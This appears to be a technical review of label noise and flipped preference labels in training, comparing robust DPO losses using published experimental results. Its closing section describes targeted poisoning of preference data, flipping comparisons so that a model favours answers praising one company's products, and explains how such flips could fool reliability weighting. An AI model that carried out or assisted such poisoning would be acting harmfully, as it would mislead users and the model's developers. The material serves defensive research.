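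Recent audits show that one data set's error rate is a poor guide to another's. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen for their difficulty, and counted an image as mislabelled if none of its accepted labels matched anything annotators had found in it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, compared automatic labels with known correct ones.

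| Data | Share of wrong labels |
| --- | --- |
| RVL-CDIP, all documents | 10.5% |
| RVL-CDIP, résumés only | 1.5% |
| RVL-CDIP, letters only | 31.3% |
| ImageNet-Hard, 5,464 checked images | 32% |
| Clothing1M, verified part | 38.3% |
| News articles, four automatic labelling methods | 12.3% to 44.1% |
| Medical images of organs, three automatic labelling methods | 17.9% to 76.2% |

The news articles are the same in every case, so the range of 32 points comes entirely from the labelling method. Automated checks don't replace the expert. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the automated judges flagged 17% of the labels as wrong on images where 32% were wrong, and missed 60% of the errors.

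An audit also needs a definition of a correct label. RVL-CDIP was published without criteria for its categories, so Larson and Leach had to supply them before they could count errors. A single error rate also does not measure how much each error matters. In the Kenyan data, Lin and colleagues found that a measure of species diversity fell from 8.16 to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels. Mistaking cattle for a lion affects this measure more than confusing two common related species, because it adds a rare species to the data.

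These figures mostly reflect honest mistakes, so none of them is an attack budget. The number of labels an attacker can change depends on who can write labels. A language model mislabelled 40% of the questions in one of the sets that Nguyen and colleagues used, but an outsider may have no account through which to change those labels. A contractor who labels a whole data set alone and gets 1% of it wrong could, if hostile, change every label.

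The engineer can bound an attacker's budget by multiplying the number of accounts the attacker could plausibly control by the number of labels each can contribute. With a cap of ten reports each, 100 accounts can contribute 1,000 labels, or 10% of a set of 10,000. Lowering the cap to two reduces that share to 2%. For paid annotators, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention "crowdturfing", in which malicious annotators collude to manipulate labels. If each label is the majority vote of three randomly assigned annotators, colluders control 2.8% of the labels when they make up 10% of the workforce and 10.4% when they make up 20% (own calculation). Random assignment is essential because colluders who can choose their tasks will choose the same ones. A separate cap for each kind of message also limits attacks that concentrate on one kind.

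For a method that treats µ as an estimate, the engineer can add the budget to the audited error rate. For a cautious setting, as in the kernel correction, the engineer can use the budget to simulate an attack. They flip 10% of the labels in a copy of the training data as harmfully as they can, train at several values of µ, and test each filter on trusted data. They measure the premium by training on the unaltered data and the protection by training on the attacked copy, then use the break-even formula to calculate how likely an attack must be to justify each setting. If the simulated attack is weaker than a real one, the engineer will usually underestimate the protection and choose too low a µ.

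## Flipped preferences in training language models

Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A comparison has only two possible labels, so a wrong mark is a label flip. The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict the marks, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the reward model.

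Write π(a) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, and π₀(a) for the probability before this training began. If a₁ is the answer marked better and a₂ the other one, the pair has the score

s = β · log[π(a₁)/π₀(a₁)] − β · log[π(a₂)/π₀(a₂)],

where the user chooses β, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO minimises log(1 + e^(−s)), which is the logistic loss with this score. The model's predicted chance that an annotator prefers a₁ is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which starts at 50%. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of a₁ and halving that of a₂ raises p only to 53.5%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion (own calculation). Such factors are possible because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of word probabilities.

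A flipped preference swaps the two answers and reverses the sign of s, just as a flipped spam label reverses the sign of y·f(x). But a spam filter can classify an email using only the sign of its score. In DPO, the size of the score measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so a correction that would leave a filter's decisions unchanged can still change what a language model writes.

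### A disputed true rate

It is often unclear which preference labels are wrong. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden quality and the chance that a person prefers A depends on the difference in quality. Under this model, the 30% of labels that favour B are not errors, so the mislabelling rate ρ is zero. If the majority's choice counts as correct, those labels are errors and ρ is 30%.

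*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides annotation into two stages. An annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then distraction or deliberate tampering may flip the recorded preference. Under this definition, ρ includes only flips from the second stage. The recorded preferences alone don't show which stage produced an unexpected choice, just as spam labels alone don't show whether an unusual label is an error or an exception.

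Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) estimated in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that about 25% of the preference labels are wrong in Anthropic HH, a widely used collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The estimate assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability near zero, which requires nearly everyone to agree on the better answer. When the researchers read the pairs their method had rejected, they found many harmful requests for which both answers supplied the information. An annotator choosing between two bad answers may not have made a mistake, so part of the 25% probably reflects ambiguity rather than error.

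Experimenters can avoid the dispute by flipping preferences only on pairs with a clear winner. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) kept only pairs whose quality scores differed by more than a threshold before flipping any, and Xu and colleagues did much the same. The mislabelling rate ρ is then known, but this method removes the closely matched pairs that are common in real data.

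### Adding or subtracting the reversed pair

Two simple losses let the user give DPO an assumed rate µ. The conservative loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell, is label smoothing for pairs. It gives weight 1 − µ to the pair as marked and adds the reversed pair with weight µ. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the unbiased loss from *Learning with Noisy Labels* to pairs, so it subtracts the reversed pair instead. If ℓ(s) is DPO's loss, then ℓ(−s) = ℓ(s) + s, and the two losses simplify to (own derivation)

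- conservative: ℓ(s) + µ · s
- unbiased: ℓ(s) − µ/(1 − 2µ) · s

DPO pulls a pair's score upwards with strength 1 − p. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the conservative loss subtracts µ from this strength, which penalises a high score, while the unbiased loss adds µ/(1 − 2µ), which rewards one. The table gives the resulting strength for three values of p (own calculation).

| Loss | p = 1% (model contradicts the mark) | p = 50% (undecided) | p = 99% (model agrees) |
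| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Conservative, µ = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Conservative, µ = 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.10 | −0.39 |
| Unbiased, µ = 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Unbiased, µ = 0.4 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.01 |

With the conservative loss, the pull reaches zero at p = 1 − µ and then reverses. A high µ is therefore the cautious choice, because it lowers the cap on how far a mark can move the model. With the unbiased loss, the pull never falls below µ/(1 − 2µ), so training keeps raising the score of a pair that the model already ranks as marked, even if the mark is wrong.

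Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their unbiased loss pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. They argue that the average push is still in the right direction, and stronger than DPO's, because fewer than half of the pairs are flipped. When the model is undecided on a pair and ρ and µ are both 0.4, the average push towards the better answer is 0.10 with DPO, 0.02 with the conservative loss and 0.50 with the unbiased loss, the same as DPO would give if no pairs were flipped (own calculation).

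A high µ makes the unbiased loss weight labels more evenly. DPO's gradient is 99 times as large for a label to which the model assigns a probability of p = 1% as for one at p = 99%. With the unbiased loss at µ = 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5. As µ nears one half, the term in s dominates and the loss approaches the unhinged loss, which is robust to random flips. The optimisers commonly used for language models rescale their updates, so the relative weights may matter more than the overall size of the gradient. But DPO has no separate penalty to limit the scores, so the length of training and the learning rate have to limit them.

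### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and later scored the trained model's reviews. They randomly flipped 40% of the preference labels on 10,000 training pairs. They also tested both corrections in the older procedure that uses a separate reward model.

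Their other task was dialogue, using the Anthropic data with no added flips. Another language model judged whether the trained model's answer was better than the one marked as better in the data. The figures are the improvement in this win rate over the starting model.

| Test | No correction | Conservative | Unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, DPO, mean reward after 1,000 steps | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
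| Film reviews, separate reward model, mean reward | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2-large, improvement | 22.20% | 18.34% | 24.32% |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7b, improvement | 45.78% | 39.16% | 51.20% |

On the film reviews, the unbiased loss and DPO trained on clean labels both scored 0.99. The conservative loss did worse than no correction in all three DPO comparisons but better than no correction when used with a separate reward model, so its effect depends on the rest of the training procedure.

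Their theory assumes that the user knows ρ, and the guarantee weakens by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ) as flips become more frequent. In practice they tuned µ. For dialogue they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with the unbiased loss and chose 0.1, which ranked held-out test pairs best. They also used 0.1 for the conservative loss, although another value might have suited that loss better. They give no results for the other three values and do not state the µ for the film reviews. The paper therefore doesn't show how much a wrong rate reduces accuracy.

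### Given the true rate, and given a wrong one

In a later comparison, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used the true rate for both losses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. The figures are win rates against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels, averaged over three runs.

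| Marks flipped | DPO | Conservative, µ = ρ | Unbiased, µ = ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

The unbiased loss undid part of the damage, and the conservative loss made it worse. Differences in the size of the scores may explain this ranking. If one answer is clearly better but 30% of the marks on similar pairs are flipped, then with µ = 0.3 the model's p would settle at 70% with DPO and 58% with the conservative loss, while the unbiased loss would drive it towards 100% (own calculation). The conservative loss therefore leaves the model closer to its starting point, with less of the intended improvement. A lower β would make up for some of this, because the same score then corresponds to a larger change in the model. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each loss.

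Neither result shows what happens when µ is too high. The nearest test is a simulation by Luo and colleagues in which the true preferences follow a known linear formula. They measured error as the distance between the fitted and true coefficients, relative to the size of the true ones, and tuned every method on clean validation data. With no flips, the error was 0.162 for DPO and 0.445 for the unbiased loss. They attribute the unbiased loss's higher error to its assuming a positive flip rate. Averaged over random flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error was 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for the unbiased loss. Compared with DPO, the unbiased loss therefore increased the error by 0.283 without flips and reduced it by 0.226 with them (own calculation).

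Both numbers mostly reflect the size of the fitted coefficients. The angle between the fitted and true coefficients, which determines how the model ranks answers, averaged 0.383 with flips for both DPO and the unbiased loss. This agrees with the theory for symmetric noise, in which a correction changes the predicted probabilities but not the decisions.

The unbiased loss did not always help, even at high flip rates. Fujisawa and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the preference labels in a multilingual dataset of conversations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO had a win rate of 58.0% and the unbiased loss had 57.4%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, DPO had 60.2% and the unbiased loss had 59.9%.

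### A flip probability for each pair

A single µ cannot describe marks that are wrong more often on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability µᵢ for each pair i and train on

−log[(1 − µᵢ) · p + µᵢ · (1 − p)],

which is forward correction with a different rate for every example. A logistic regression predicts µᵢ from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the language model finds their wording, and the model's own scores. After a warm-up that fits this regression, training alternates between the regression and the language model. If µᵢ rises above one half, the loss treats the mark as reversed.

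Xu and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of the Anthropic data in which answers by GPT-4 replace weak ones. Another logistic regression, using the same kinds of features, picked the pairs to flip, so the flips were not random. To make the test harder, they gave their method only the lengths. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs, without added flips, that a 1-billion-parameter model ranked correctly. The win rate is against the starting model.

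| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy, 0% and 40% flipped | HH_Golden accuracy, 0% and 40% flipped | HH_Golden win rate, 0% and 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 68.2%, 51.9% | 98.9%, 58.6% | 87.0%, 26.9% |
| Conservative | 67.2%, 53.9% | 99.2%, 60.9% | 88.4%, 49.1% |
| Unbiased | 70.1%, 47.7% | 96.8%, 56.8% | 77.3%, 54.1% |
| One probability per pair | 73.1%, 70.8% | 99.6%, 98.8% | 88.7%, 78.6% |

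In these tests, the separate probabilities gave large protection against flips without visibly reducing performance when no flips were added. The unbiased loss fell below 50% accuracy on UltraFeedback, which is worse than guessing. On HH_Golden without added flips, its win rate was almost ten points below DPO's. The unbiased loss is identical to DPO's at µ = 0, so this gap suggests that the run used a positive µ, unless it was due to chance or another difference between the runs.

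How well the separate probabilities work depends on the kind of flip. The rule that picked the flipped pairs resembled the one the method looks for. On HH_Golden, the better answers also come from a different writer, which makes a reversed pair easy to recognise. The UltraFeedback columns are not fully comparable, because the runs without added flips trained on all 61,100 pairs, while the runs with added flips trained on the 42,400 pairs with a clear winner.

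The training schedule also affects accuracy. With 20% of the preference labels in HH_Golden flipped, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy of 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it. Their test pairs had no added flips. A user whose only data includes flipped labels could not compare schedules as reliably.

### A loss without an assumed rate

Fujisawa and colleagues asked how much influence a flipped pair keeps when the model is almost certain that its mark is wrong. They proved that this influence does not fall to zero with DPO, and that the unbiased loss raises its limit while the conservative loss lowers it. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, brings the influence down to zero. It contains no µ but has a setting γ, and its pull on a pair's score is

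γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)² (own derivation).

At the default γ = 2, the pull is 0.375 on an undecided pair and 0.0006 at p = 1%. As with forward correction, a correct mark therefore has as little effect as a flipped one if the model is confident enough in the opposite answer.

Hölder-DPO also estimates ρ, but the estimate depends on γ. With 40% of the film-review preferences flipped, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. Choosing γ to make the estimate accurate would require knowing ρ, so the original problem partly remains. However, the mean reward changed little across these three values of γ (0.942, 0.956 and 0.947), and Fujisawa and colleagues kept γ = 2 in their main experiments without using a clean validation set.

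In the multilingual test with 40% of the preference labels flipped, Hölder-DPO reached win rates of 63.1% and 64.7% with the two models, about five points above DPO. On HH_Golden, Fujisawa and colleagues report the highest win rate for their loss at flip rates from zero to 40%. But on the original Anthropic data, plain DPO did better after they removed the suspected flips than Hölder-DPO did on the full data. They expected this, because simpler losses can make better use of clean labels. The result suggests that the robust loss may reduce performance on some clean data, although no reduction appeared on HH_Golden.

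### Weights for doubtful marks

In October 2026 Luo and colleagues proposed giving each pair a reliability weight w, the probability that its mark shows the true preference. A weight of 1 trusts the mark, one half ignores it and 0 reverses it. If every pair had the weight 1 − µ, the method would be forward correction with a single rate. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the model with ordinary DPO.
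2. Divide each pair's score by a measure of how widely the scores spread.
3. Keep w = 1 for every pair whose mark the model accepts or contradicts only mildly, and lower w for the rest.
4. Train again with these weights, and repeat.

The user sets how strong a contradiction must be before w falls. For the language-model tests, Luo and colleagues chose this cut-off on one run with 20% of the marks flipped and used it in all the others. The win rates against DPO trained on unflipped marks were 52.8% with no added flips, 53.4% at 10%, 53.7% at 20% and 55.1% at 30%. In the simulation without flips, where they tuned on clean data, the error was 0.178, compared with 0.162 for DPO. Without added flips, protection therefore worsened results slightly in the simulation and not at all in the language-model test.

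The gain may not come from finding the flipped pairs. The method lowered the weight of only about 30% of them, and at least half of the pairs whose weight it lowered had not been flipped. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, spread its corrections over flipped and unflipped pairs in proportion to their numbers and did equally well, with an average win rate of 54.0% against 54.1%. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no added flips. They may work partly by limiting how closely the model fits doubtful pairs in general, or they may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback.

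It is also hard to tell from a single preference label whether it has been flipped. Luo and colleagues proved that if a label has a 50% prior chance of being flipped, even someone who knows what share of people prefer each answer will misjudge whether it was flipped as often as people prefer the less popular answer. If people split 90 to 10 between two answers, that is one time in ten.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

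None of these four papers tests flips that an attacker chose for their effect on the trained model. The duelling-bandit guarantees cover such flips, but they apply to a learner that picks its own comparisons, not to one trained on a fixed set.

The closest substitute is a simulation in which Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, so that the errors pushed the model in one direction. The angle between fitted and true coefficients was 0.591 for DPO, 0.566 with reliability weights and 0.153 for training on the correct labels. Even after tuning on clean data, the weights removed only about 6% of the angle that the flips added (own calculation), but they reduced the overall error from 0.666 to 0.526.

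Reliability weighting uses an early version of the model to estimate how reliable each label is, and an attacker can corrupt that version. The guarantees from Luo and colleagues require the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction, and they note that a minority of flips can prevent this if the flips depend on the features of the pairs. Suppose 200 of 20,000 comparisons concern one company's products, and an attacker flips 150 of them to favour answers that praise the products. The overall flip rate is only 0.75%, so a global µ set to that rate changes almost nothing. If the initial fit favours the praise, it disagrees with the 50 correct labels, and the method lowers their weights instead of the weights of the flipped labels.

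Comparisons on other topics would help if they taught the model a general standard, such as accuracy, that the false praise violates. They would help less if the praise were well written and plausible, because the model could then learn that it was wrong only from labels on comparisons about those products.
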